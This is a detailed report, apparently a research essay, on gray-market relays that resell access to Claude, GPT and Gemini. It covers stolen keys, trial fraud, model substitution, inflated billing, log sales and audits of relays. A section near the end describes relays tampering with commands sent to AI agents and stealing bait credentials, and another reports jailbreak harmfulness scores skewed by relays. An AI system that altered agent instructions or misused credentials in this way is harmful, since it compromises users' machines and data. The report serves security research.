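Two weeks later, a different part of the government, the Cyberspace Administration of China, was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Its officials had questioned staff at both companies but had not decided on any penalty. It had also summoned all seven companies that Anthropic accused in its September report. The agency, which is China's internet regulator, licenses AI services, polices the movement of data out of the country, and can order products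 withdrawn without going to court (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*).

The investigation concerned data leaving China. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, whom Anthropic believes had ties to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military sites. Others were engineers building a case management system for a city police force. They thought they were using Chinese models, but their material went to an American company.

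Jing Yang, one of the reporters who broke the story, wrote that the regulator chose the two companies because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Alibaba's campaign against Claude was by far the largest, but Stan notes that it is not the focus of the investigation. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi also fed its customers' conversations into Claude, but many of those came through services that Americans and Europeans commonly use. Beijing therefore seems to have been less troubled by the copying, or by the privacy of foreigners, than by the exposure of Chinese state secrets.

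Ordinary relays have the same problem on a smaller scale, since every request they forward to Claude leaves China. One of the Moonshot customers was an engineer at a large state-owned company who exposed internal code and working passwords while using what he thought was a Chinese model. An engineer who pastes the same material into a relay sends it to both Anthropic and the relay's operator, who may keep a copy.

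## Stolen keys, trial credits and why resold access is cheap

Most relays charge far less than Anthropic's official price, even though they have costs that an ordinary customer does not, such as phone numbers and replacements for banned accounts. Qian puts the usual price at one yuan for each dollar's worth of tokens and the discount at 70–90%. By contrast, the Taobao seller who asked 199 yuan for a $20 subscription was charging more than the official price.

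According to the blogger gogoduck912, relays exist partly because some customers cannot reach or pay the provider, which the blogger expects to be a permanent problem, and partly because relays can exploit inconsistencies in the provider's prices. The first reason explains why a programmer in Hangzhou needs a relay, but not why the relay is cheap. For the relay to be cheap, someone else has to bear part of the cost, or the customer has to receive less than she paid for.

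### What a dollar of tokens costs

One yuan is about 14 cents, so a customer who pays one yuan for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar gets a discount of about 86%.

Some offers are much cheaper. Lenhard (2026), in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, found a package on a relay operator's price-comparison site that gave buyers $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $61. Each dollar of credit therefore cost about 0.13 yuan, or just under two US cents, a 98% discount. The article mistakenly gives this as "roughly $0.13 of usage per $1 spent", which would make the relay nearly eight times as expensive as Anthropic. The 0.13 is the price in yuan of a dollar of usage.

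This was an advertised price, and buyers may not have received the full credit or the model they paid for. But relays compete hard on price. Lenhard found several comparison sites, affiliate programs that reward referrals, and a directory with a daily lottery for API keys.

Explanations for the discount differ in how well the evidence supports them, and nobody has measured how much of it each one accounts for.

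| Source of margin | Who bears the cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting flat subscriptions | Provider | Documented; size unknown |
| Trial and startup credits | Provider or cloud company | Documented; size unknown |
| Education and corporate discounts | Provider | Alleged; size unknown |
| Unpaid or reversed card charges | Mostly the provider | Alleged for relays; size unknown |
| Stolen keys | Owner of the key, unless the provider forgives the bill | Documented; share of relay supply unknown |
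| Model substitution | Customer | Documented for some relays |
| Sale of customers' logs | Customer, through loss of privacy | Alleged; size unknown |

### Filling up a subscription

Sellers who divide a $200 Claude plan among several customers profit from the gap between Anthropic's subscription and API prices. The same work can cost far more through the metered API than under a subscription, which charges a flat fee for use up to a limit.

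A flat fee works for the provider as long as most subscribers leave much of their allowance unused. A programmer sleeps, goes to meetings and takes weekends off. A relay can use the same plan almost all the time by filling one customer's idle hours with another's work.

A relay that charges one yuan per dollar of tokens, at Anthropic's API prices, has to sell $1,400 of usage to recover the $200 it paid for the plan. The table gives the same calculation for other discounts. The calculation leaves out the cost of servers, staff and phone numbers, so the real break-even point is higher.

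| Relay's price for $1 of tokens | Discount | Usage needed to recover $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 yuan (30 cents) | 70% | About $670 |
| 1 yuan (14 cents) | 86% | $1,400 |
| 0.7 yuan (10 cents) | 90% | $2,000 |
| 0.13 yuan (just under 2 cents) | 98% | About $11,000 |

Heavy users often say that a $200 plan gives them thousands of dollars' worth of API usage a month. If they are right, subscriptions alone could support a relay that charges one yuan. Lenhard's package would be hard to support this way, since each plan would have to supply about $11,000 of usage a month for the operator to break even.

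Bans raise a relay's costs. If Anthropic closes an account after a week and gives no refund, the relay has paid $200 for about a quarter of the month's allowance. Better detection can therefore raise a relay's prices even if the relay always finds another account.

### Free credit

According to Qian, some suppliers register API accounts in bulk to collect the $5 of free credit that Anthropic gives new customers. At one yuan per dollar, that credit sells for five yuan, or 71 cents. The supplier makes money only if creating the account costs less than that. A temporary email address and a rented phone number might cost less than 71 cents, but one seller said he paid a villager $14 for an identity check. If Anthropic checked every new customer's identity, this source would probably disappear.

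Cloud companies offer larger credits. Okta examined a service that sells Claude at 5–15% of the official price. According to its website, it can do this by pooling accounts that each carry a $100 bonus from Amazon Web Services. At those rates each account brings in $5 to $15. In July 2026 Amazon offered another $100 to customers who completed certain activities, which would double the revenue. Okta thinks the operators probably obtained the accounts through fraudulent registration.

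The operators had accidentally left a status page public, and it listed 881 users, 872 of them active. Few relays have exposed such a precise count of their customers, but it is unlikely that 99% of the people who had ever registered were still using the service. "Active" may only mean that the operators had not closed the account. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), a shorter article about Okta's research, reports nearly 900 active users without raising this possibility.

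This was probably a small business by the standards of the trade. The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracks together receive 3.6 million visits a month. Visits are a poor guide to the number of customers, since one developer may check her balance several times a day while her software sends requests without opening the website.

Another service that Okta examined, also with fewer than 1,000 users, attributed its prices to credits for start-ups. Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000 in credits, and Anthropic's grants range from $25,000 to $100,000. A $100,000 grant resold at 10% of the official price would bring in $10,000. The service's documentation included a sample response with a marker suggesting that it came from Google's cloud, but the responses in Okta's own test lacked that marker, so it is uncertain where the service was getting its access at the time.

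Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payment company Stripe, said in May 2026 that token thieves made up one in six new customer sign-ups at AI firms (Fortune, 2026). Some resell the tokens and others use them for their own crimes. Collison said the abuse was making free trials too expensive for AI start-ups to offer.

Stripe's Lin and Wang report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that the company detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025, and that AI companies accounted for much of the increase. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, Stripe's tool blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI businesses in its first two months and saved them an estimated $4.4 million. That is about $8 per trial, so the fraud is worthwhile mainly for people who can automate it.

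Stripe and Okta have data that outsiders lack, but they also sell the remedies, so neither has an obvious reason to make the problem look small. Stripe sells the tool that blocked the trials, and Okta recommends, as a defense against fake sign-ups, a type of login that its own products support.

Okta's technical report and Kirk give different dates for the 105,000 suspicious sign-up attempts that Okta counted at an AI video company. The report says they took place between June 1, 2023, and July 1, 2026, an average of about 2,800 a month, while Kirk says they all took place within one month of 2026. A wrong year in the report would explain the difference, since June 1 to July 1, 2026, is one month.

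### Discounts and bad cards

Qian also lists education and corporate discounts among the sources of supply, but she gives no example or percentage. Such discounts would have to be very large to explain a price of one yuan per dollar. An operator who bought tokens at half price would pay 3.5 yuan for what relays sell for one, and could match that price only by taking a loss or mixing in cheaper supply.

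Unused allowances can be much cheaper, because a subscriber who will not use the rest of his month's allowance gains from selling it at any price, provided Anthropic does not ban him for it.

Some suppliers end up not paying the provider. Lenhard describes people who use up the tokens and then dispute the card charge, so the bank takes the money back from the provider. Others fund accounts with stolen cards or with prepaid cards that have a fixed limit.

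Tokens suit this kind of fraud because the customer uses them as soon as the provider delivers them. A shop that discovers a stolen card in time can hold back the parcel, but an AI company cannot recover an answer it has already sent.

Qian says that accounts bought with stolen or fraudulent cards can enter a relay's pool at almost no cost to the operator. With such an account, nearly all of the $61 from Lenhard's package would be profit. The provider would lose the cost of running the model, which is presumably less than the $3,333 it would have charged. Qian could not establish how many relays use these accounts. She thinks the suppliers of these accounts probably share some infrastructure and staff with suppliers of less dubious ones.

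### Stolen keys

Anyone who holds a working API key can use the model at the key owner's expense. Security researchers call this kind of theft LLMjacking. Microsoft's Azure keys are random strings of 52 characters, so a thief cannot realistically guess one and has to find one that has leaked.

Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), from its lawsuit against people it accuses of reselling stolen access, explains how criminals get keys. Programmers sometimes leave a key in code they publish, and criminals run programs that search public code for such keys. Others steal keys by breaking into a company's systems.

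Kirk describes theft from personal computers. A victim downloads malicious software, perhaps hidden in a copy of a popular game, and the software copies API keys and saved logins from the browser. Because a saved login keeps a person signed in between visits, a thief who has it can enter the account without the password or the second check that many services require. He can then use the victim's subscription, while an API key gives him metered access.

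Okta analyzed a collection of stolen data that appeared on a Telegram channel on August 2, 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained thousands of valid saved logins for major technology and AI companies, along with dozens of valid API keys. The number of logins is a poor measure of AI theft because many were for Google, Microsoft and Amazon accounts, which people also use for many other things. There was perhaps one valid key for every hundred machines, but a thief can run up a large bill with a single key if it has no spending limit.

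When someone uses a stolen API key, the provider bills the key's owner. Kirk reports that in April 2026 a software architect found a $25,000 charge for usage he had not authorized, and that another organization's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud. Kirk names neither victim and does not say whether the providers forgave the charges. If a reseller had sold all of the second victim's usage at 10% of the official price, he would have collected about $100,000.

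Willison (2026), a programmer, wants providers to offer strict spending caps that would stop his applications as soon as they reached a limit he had set. Kirk also recommends caps. A cap would not prevent theft, but it would reduce both the owner's loss and the key's value to a reseller.

Willison is also wary of putting his own AI applications online, because a company can end up paying for strangers' requests even if nobody steals its key. According to Lenhard, resellers send traffic through customer support chatbots that don't strictly limit what they will answer. A shop with a refund chatbot could therefore end up paying for someone else's programming help.

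### Microsoft's case against a network of resellers

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to generate images that its rules prohibit. It traced the activity to a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes developers who built the tools, providers who adapted them and sold access at different levels of service and price, and buyers who made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

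Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and the court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

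The owners of the stolen keys included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft's public statement says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources, but the complaint says it is unknown exactly how the defendants obtained all the keys. At least one defendant had been active on a website known for trading breached data.

After the court unsealed the case, people who appeared to belong to the group began writing to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One message described a relay with more than 3,500 users that was potentially being used to steal millions of dollars from Azure. Microsoft published the message, but its complaint claimed a loss of only "at least $5,000", the threshold for suing under the computer fraud law. The larger figures therefore come from an anonymous accuser who may have wanted to make rivals look worse.

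Some customers apparently wanted ordinary access. Microsoft says three of the unnamed users, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, got into its systems without generating anything that broke its content rules. The Danish user could presumably have bought the service legally, so price or anonymity may have mattered more than location.

The case establishes that resellers have built a service on stolen keys, but it does not involve a Chinese relay, and nobody has shown how much of the Chinese trade depends on theft. Customers would not know whether their requests were sent with a stolen key.

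### Giving customers less than they paid for

A relay can also save money by sending requests to a cheaper model than the one it sold. If it charges 14 cents for a dollar's worth of Anthropic's best model but uses a model that would cost five cents for the same work, it makes nine cents without needing a discounted account. Qian says a relay can substitute a smaller Claude model or, at worst, a Chinese model such as GLM or Qwen. Tests have confirmed that some relays swap models.

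Operators can also charge for more tokens than the work should need. A programming tool resends much of the same material with each request, such as the code it is working on and the conversation so far. Anthropic normally stores this material for a short time and charges much less to read it again. The saving disappears when a relay moves the customer to another account, because that account has nothing stored.

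At one yuan per dollar, a customer loses her entire discount if she pays for seven times as many tokens as she would have used with Anthropic. But the extra tokens also use up the relay's own accounts, so the operator does not necessarily profit from them. He would profit more reliably by billing for tokens the customer never used. Qian notes that outsiders find it hard to tell deliberate overcharging from the side effects of switching accounts.

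### The alleged trade in logs

Chinese developers describe the relay business as "one fish, three meals." Operators profit from marking up access, from swapping models and inflating token counts, and from selling records of customers' prompts and the model's replies. Several developers told Qian or wrote publicly that cheap access serves mainly to attract customers and that the real profit comes from the logs.

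The logs could be valuable to AI companies as training data for their own models. When someone uses Claude to write software, the log contains a real problem, the model's attempts to solve it, and often the solution that worked. But Qian could not confirm that logs are being sold. She found several collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear source on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data. They could have come from relays, but anyone with an account could have produced them.

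Others are less cautious. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* states as fact that proxy servers harvest users' requests and sell the logs. Anthropic's accusation against SenseTime is better evidence because it identifies a buyer, though it comes from a competitor. If true, it shows that some intermediaries sell logs, but not how common the practice is or whether the income pays for the discounts.

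Qian argues that relays need income from selling logs to charge 10% or even 5% of the official price. The service Okta studied makes this doubtful, since it charged 5–15% and attributed its prices to free credit. Its operators may also have sold logs without saying so, but they would not have needed to. A relay supplied by stolen keys or bad cards would need the money even less.

Cheap access also limits what logs can be worth. If the relay behind Lenhard's package bought its tokens at 10% of the official price, the $3,333 of usage would cost it $333. It would receive $61 from the customer, so it would have to sell the logs for $272 to break even. An AI company that only wanted Claude's answers could buy the same package for $61 and ask its own questions. It would pay more only for something it could not get that way, such as evidence of which solutions worked for real engineers.

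Even if AI companies never bought the logs, an operator could search them for passwords or business secrets, and some developers warn of fraud and blackmail based on leaked conversations. To avoid sending their code through a stranger's server, others have built their own relays and published the instructions.

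## What buyers receive: tests of resold models

A relay controls the model name attached to each reply and the token count on the bill, so its customers cannot rely on either. Several research groups have bought access to relays, sent the same questions to them and to the official APIs, and compared the results.

### Three relays against the official models

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at the CISPA research center in Germany, tested three of the 17 relays they had traced through academic papers, chosen for their popularity, open access and range of models. Each relay sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which made 24 combinations of relay and model. None of the eight was a Claude model.

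Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the largest gap. It answered 83.82% of a set of medical licensing questions correctly through Google's API, but about 37% through the relays. On a test of legal reasoning, the relays scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower. One medical question concerned a patient in active labor with major bleeding who asked to leave a hospital not equipped for high-risk pregnancies. In all three attempts, the official model correctly answered that the hospital should treat her and then transfer her after a written request. The relays gave the same wrong answer in all nine attempts.

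On competition mathematics and graduate-level science, the three relays scored an average of 2.64, 6.46 and 9.81 points below the official models. Some individual drops were much larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 40 points lower on the mathematics test at one relay. A customer who tried that relay on easier questions might not have noticed a problem.

### How a model fingerprint works

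When repeatedly asked to pick a random number from a list, a language model chooses some numbers far more often than others, and these numbers differ from model to model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to test relays. The method sends a relay five multiple-choice questions of this kind, 50 times each, and compares the frequency of each answer with its frequency from the official API. If the two sets of frequencies differ by more than chance would explain, the result counts as a mismatch.

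The 250 requests cost less than five cents for each of the four models priced, and the test was correct more than 99% of the time for those models. But someone has to collect the official answers first. A developer in Hangzhou cannot do that herself, so she would have to trust a fingerprint that someone abroad had recorded and hope that the provider had not changed the model since.

Zhang and colleagues used an older tool called LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions, converts the answers into a point in a mathematical space, and finds the known model whose point is nearest. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the nearest model was not the one the relay had advertised. In three more, the nearest model matched the advertised one, but the distance was unusually large. GPT-5 from two of the relays looked like GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download. GPT-4o mini from the third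 looked like Qwen2.5-7B, another small Chinese model. Two relays that sold DeepSeek's reasoning model seemed to be serving its ordinary chat model.

Four of the 11 mismatches do not look like attempts to save money. At one relay, the model sold as GPT-4o mini resembled the larger and more expensive GPT-4o, and at another, the model sold as GPT-5 mini resembled GPT-5. A relay has no obvious reason to give customers a better model than they paid for. At two relays, the model sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash resembled its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. LLMmap may have confused closely related models, although a relay might also redirect requests for an old model to a newer one.

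The number of other mismatches that are real depends on how often LLMmap raises false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three honest and three dishonest services they had set up, and it wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that it wrongly flagged five of 16 genuine models, or 31%. When they varied the instructions and settings, as a business building on a model would, it raised a false alarm in 19 of 30 trials.

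Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had some interest in a poor result. But they tested 16 models, and Zhang and colleagues' honest services covered only three. If the false alarm rate is 3%, nearly all of the 11 mismatches would be real. At 31%, the test would produce seven or eight false alarms on average even if all 24 combinations were genuine, and 11 mismatches would suggest that only about five were real.

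Some relays now advertise that their models have passed verification, and websites have appeared that test and rank relays. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public descriptions of some of these sites and found no false alarm rates or other data that would let a buyer interpret the scores.

### Why a mismatch does not prove substitution

A reliable mismatch shows only that the relay's answers differ from the official ones, and the relay may still be using the right model in a different way. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three relays that did so badly on the medical questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays had switched off or reduced the reasoning the model does before answering, which costs money to run. If so, customers received the model they had paid for, but it answered worse because it reasoned less or not at all.

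The three relays also agreed with the official model on nearly the same share of medical questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%. Operators who lowered quality independently would be unlikely to get such similar results. The three may have bought from the same supplier, or used the same default setting, since many relays run on the same open-source software.

Hidden instructions can have a large effect too. In an early trial, Wu and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 to refuse any question whose answer it did not know. The official model got six of 40 answers right with the instruction and 20 right without it. A relay that adds its own instruction could therefore make a genuine model look like a cheap one. Miao and colleagues also found that even minor configuration changes made some genuine models fail their test.

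A relay can also pass a test while secretly serving a different model. Zhang and colleagues gave the same graduate-level science questions to GPT-4o mini and to Qwen2.5-7B, the model that seemed to be replacing it. GPT-4o mini scored 44.61% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93%. Their scores differed clearly only on the harder mathematics test, where GPT-4o mini scored 14.44% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33%. Most customers would not notice such a swap in everyday use.

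A relay may also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. Wu and colleagues simulated this by mixing answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with answers from the cheaper, weaker GPT-6 Luna. Their test detected the substitution in only 4% of simulations when Luna supplied a quarter of the answers, and in 78% when it supplied half. A relay that recognizes test questions could send only those to the genuine model.

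### Twenty relays selling newer models

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and ten charged the same or more. For each model, they prepared 25 questions that the official version answered correctly and cheaper models tended to get wrong. They asked each relay each question five times and flagged a relay if its accuracy differed from the official model's by more than chance would explain.

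The researchers flagged seven of the ten cheap relays but only two of the ten more expensive ones. Some of the gaps were very large. At one cheap relay, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% through Anthropic's own API. The two flags in the more expensive group were weaker evidence of substitution. One relay was flagged only because the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers. The other seemed to be passing requests through a programming tool, whose instructions could have affected the answers.

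If price made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as seven against two would occur by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. A stricter way of counting flags gave seven against one and a lower p-value of 0.02, but Wu and colleagues added it after the first result missed that cutoff and do not treat it as stronger evidence. They had also enlarged their sample after seeing early results from cheap relays. The study therefore suggests that cheap relays are worse but does not establish it.

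Fang and colleagues compare prices more cleanly. Their method relies on obscure questions that a model answers consistently, including ones it gets wrong. Two models may both give the correct date for a famous battle, but they are unlikely to give the same wrong date for a minor one. The method raised no false alarms on 16 genuine models and detected every swap that would have saved a relay money.

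Seven of the tested relays sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a lower and a higher price. The lower-priced version failed testing at five relays and the higher-priced version at one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, two lower-priced versions and one higher-priced version failed. Because the seller and the advertised model were the same in each comparison, differences between sellers cannot explain the result. Paying more at the same relay seems to improve the odds of getting the real model but does not guarantee it.

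A relay's quality can also change within days. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, and seven gained or lost a flag. Some of the seven had been close to the threshold, but others changed substantially. One relay that charged the official price matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round but fell 25 points behind it in the second. On repeated attempts at the same question, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes implied that nobody had yet won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature. The relay may have begun sending part of its traffic to an older model.

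#### What the sample says about China

Wu and colleagues found relays by asking chatbots for recommendations, reading community lists and searching the web in English. They included only relays that had an English interface, took credit cards or PayPal, and required a deposit of no more than $15. They sent every request from the United States. These conditions exclude the typical Chinese relay, which takes payment through Alipay or WeChat and serves customers in Chinese.

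The study therefore does not measure the Chinese market, where relays could be better or worse than the ones it tested. Relays in China commonly charge 70–90% less than the official price, while Wu and colleagues counted a relay as cheap if it charged even 6% less. Larger discounts give an operator more reason to lower quality. But Chinese relays compete for programmers who use Claude all day and may leave if the quality drops. The three relays in Zhang and colleagues' study are probably closer to the Chinese market, because most of the academics whose papers led to those relays worked in places such as China, but three is too small a sample to represent thousands of relays.

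### Lost conversations and padded bills

A relay can save money by dropping part of the conversation history that the customer's software resends with each message. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested for this at ten commercial services that sell several companies' models through one account. They did not name the services, so some may be lawful aggregators.

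The tool GateScope tests a model's memory in a 25-turn conversation. It gives the model an identity and a user preference early on, changes the preference halfway through, and later checks what the model remembers. Over five conversations, the official GPT-4o passed all 15 checks, while one service's version passed only six. The service may have been cutting the conversation history or using a weaker model. Either would make the model forget instructions a programmer gave it an hour earlier.

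GateScope also estimates whether each answer came from the advertised model. It correctly identified 97% of answers from the official GPT-5. For the nine services that sold GPT-5, the share of answers it attributed to GPT-5 ranged from 13% to 97%. The researchers interpret the low scores as a sign that services may have substituted another model, but this evidence is open to the same doubts as other fingerprints.

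Billing looked better. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten services charged the amount expected from their published prices and reported token counts. The other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%.

However, a bill can match the reported token count even when that count is inflated. Wu and colleagues found one question that OpenAI's API counted as 36 tokens and three relays counted as more than 4,400. In all, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. Six relays let the researchers check their account balance before and after the tests, and all six had charged exactly what their reported counts implied. One of those six was reporting inflated counts, so its customers were paying for the extra tokens.

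Most of that relay's surplus was cached input, repeated material that providers bill at a discount. By the relay's own figures, cached input made up about 29% of its charges for GPT-6 Astra. The surplus per request was about the same size for every question, so it made up a larger share of the bill for customers who asked short ones.

The relay may have invented the extra tokens, or it may have added a long hidden instruction to every request and charged customers for it. The largest surplus, about 59,500 tokens, came from the relay that seemed to use a programming tool. Such tools send long instructions with their requests. If the operator was reselling a subscription meant for the tool, its customers may have been paying for instructions unrelated to their questions.

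Relays could also charge customers more by making answers longer, since customers pay for every word. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a seller could secretly make a model more than ten times as wordy while reducing its accuracy by less than two percentage points on average.

To detect whether a service is inflating the length of its answers, Chen and colleagues ask a question once normally and once with a request for a longer answer. A model already pushed to be wordy has less room to expand, so its two answers differ less in length than they otherwise would. On models whose behavior the researchers controlled, the test caught about 85% of cases with a false alarm rate below 2%. It flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. The study covered paid AI services in general, so that share is not an estimate for relays. A service might also ask for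 detailed answers because it thinks customers prefer them, but Chen and colleagues still count this as inflation if the customer does not know about it.

### Tampering with code and credentials

Relays pose a greater danger to people who use AI agents, programs that let a model take actions on a computer. When an agent needs to install a package or run a command, the model sends an instruction and the user's machine carries it out. A relay can change that instruction before it reaches the machine, and the altered version still looks like something the model wrote.

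Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 relays: 28 paid ones from Taobao, Xianyu and online shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine relays, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code. The researchers also let the relays see bait credentials, which they owned and monitored. After bait cloud credentials passed through each of 17 relays, someone used or tried to use them. In an eighteenth case, someone emptied a cryptocurrency wallet after its key passed through a relay.

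Some relays tampered selectively. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes one that changed instructions only after dozens of ordinary requests and another that targeted sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking for approval. A buyer who tried either relay briefly could have missed the tampering.

Customers can also be exposed when a relay's operator is honest, because a request may pass through several relays before it reaches a provider and the customer sees only the first. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and strangers used them. The decoys received about two billion tokens of traffic and 99 credentials. In 401 of the 440 programming sessions, the agent was running without human approval. If criminals had run the decoys, they could have read everything and changed the commands.

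Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found no confirmed malicious additions in 3,332 responses to requests for code and setup instructions. However, four relays returned instructions to use a tool that the researchers had explicitly forbidden. The tool was a harmless dummy. Of the 30 such instructions, 24 came from one relay, and none appeared in the second round.

The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues found that one of 28 paid relays tampered with code. At that rate, a sample of 20 paid relays would contain no such relay about half the time. Wu and colleagues also sent isolated questions and did not run the commands or expose any credentials, so a relay that waits for a promising target would have had little reason to act. Liu and colleagues' sample was mostly free relays, whose operators have to make money some other way. Neither study shows how often a regular customer of a paid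 Chinese relay suffers an attack.

### Where the audits disagree

The three studies that checked the advertised models at the level of individual offers reported quite different rates of failure.

| Researchers | Relays | Models | Offers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues | 6 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, GLM | 7 of 28 (25%) |
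| Wu and colleagues, first round | 20 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 | 14 of 36 (39%) |

None of these groups chose its relays at random, so the percentages describe only the services they tested. The groups also used different criteria for failing an offer. Zhang and colleagues asked which known model the answers most resembled, while Fang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues asked whether the relay matched the official model's performance on selected questions.

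The studies also differ on which models relays tend to fake. Zhang and colleagues found mismatches mainly among GPT and DeepSeek models. Fang and colleagues tested later versions and found that GPT-5.4 passed at all six relays and DeepSeek passed at all four that sold it. Six of the seven failures they found involved Claude.

Relays are more plausibly replacing Claude than DeepSeek. According to OpenRouter prices that Fang and colleagues recorded, a million input tokens cost $5 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26 cents with DeepSeek V3.2 in March 2026, so a relay could save far more by replacing Claude. Anthropic's bans also make Claude accounts hard to keep. DeepSeek is Chinese and cheap, so a relay would gain little by imitating its chat model. Some of the DeepSeek mismatches may therefore be false alarms from LLMmap, though a relay would save money on long reasoning if it replaced the reasoning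 model with the chat model.

Studies also differ on whether price indicates quality. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a relay's price and its loss of accuracy, and concluded that price is not even a weak sign of quality. But they had only 24 offers from three relays, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Fang and colleagues' comparison of two prices at the same relay is better suited to the question, and Wu and colleagues' results are consistent with Fang's.

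### Safety findings about the wrong model

AI safety researchers often try to get a model to produce something harmful and report how often they succeed. If they send their prompts through a relay, they may attribute the results to a model they never tested.

Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests to three models, both officially and through relays, using four known techniques for getting past a model's refusals. Another model scored the harmfulness of each answer. With one technique, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90, while the relays' versions scored about 0.67. A researcher using the relays would have concluded that the model was safer than it was. With a different technique and set of requests, GPT-5 mini scored 0.01 through OpenAI and 0.05 through one relay. Over 50 requests, that difference amounts to about two fully harmful answers, so the Gemini result is more serious.

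Errors in both directions can mislead people who rely on safety research. A company may leave a weakness unfixed because it reads that its model resists the attack. A researcher who reports a successful attack on GPT-5 may have broken a small Chinese model instead, and OpenAI's engineers would then be unable to reproduce it. Fingerprinting suggested that two of the three relays made this swap.

Nobody knows how many published findings are wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the experiments in the 187 papers they had traced to relays. They calculated that redoing 30% of the papers, a share they assumed for illustration, would cost between $115,000 and $140,000, mostly in researchers' time. They withheld the papers' titles and wrote to the authors privately, reasoning that most had no reason to suspect a problem when they did the work. This protects the authors' reputations, but readers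 cannot tell whether a particular paper is affected unless its published code shows where the requests went.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers use official access where they can, for example by having a co-author in a supported country run the tests. They say those who must use a relay should publish its address, the model version and the dates, check the model before the experiment and regularly during it, and keep the raw responses. These checks require comparison with the official model, so a researcher without official access would still need help from someone abroad.

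Repeated checks matter because a relay can pass one month and fail the next, as Wu and colleagues found. It is mostly too late to check the relays used in published papers, since some have closed and the others may have changed suppliers since the experiments. If the researchers did not keep the raw responses, there may be no way to find out which model they tested.

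## Russia and Iran

Chinese relays also have customers abroad. By the summer of 2026, Russian businesses were buying from them through small traders who resold access for rubles. A Russian company's main problem is payment, since Visa and Mastercard have suspended operations in the country. Iranians have even fewer ways to pay, and for much of 2026 many could not reach the foreign internet.

### What Russian companies spend

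Most of the figures for the Russian market come from GPTunneL, a Russian aggregator that sells businesses access to foreign AI models. It estimated sales through Chinese relays and similar channels at 100–150 million rubles a month, or about $1.2–1.7 million at September's exchange rate, according to the business newspaper Vedomosti's November article *Серый доступ к зарубежным ИИ-моделям оценили в 100–150 млн рублей в месяц* (2026). According to Lenta.ru's summary of that article, *В России возник бизнес по серой продаже китайских прокси* (2026), about 50 sole traders were in this business by the end of the summer. GPTunneL told the technology site CNews for *Российский бизнес тратит 100-150 миллионов в месяц на «серый» доступ* (2026) that there had been only a handful at the end of 2025.

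GPTunneL and its direct competitors pay Russian taxes and sell in their own names. GPTunneL estimates that these aggregators took in 700 million rubles in August, about $8 million. Anyone who resells OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models in Russia is part of the gray market, taxed or not, because all three companies leave Russia off their lists of supported regions. The Russian press, however, calls the aggregators legal and the sole traders gray. Aggregators and sole traders together took in 800–850 million rubles a month, though some of that may have paid for Chinese models that Russians can use openly.

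Taxed aggregators reach the models through their own foreign companies or a partner's infrastructure, so customers pay a Russian firm and need no foreign card. Value-added tax raises the price for some small businesses, according to Vedomosti, presumably those that cannot reclaim it. Businesses still spent roughly five to seven times as much with the taxed aggregators as with the sole traders, which suggests that many Russian companies care more about a dependable way to pay than about the lowest price.

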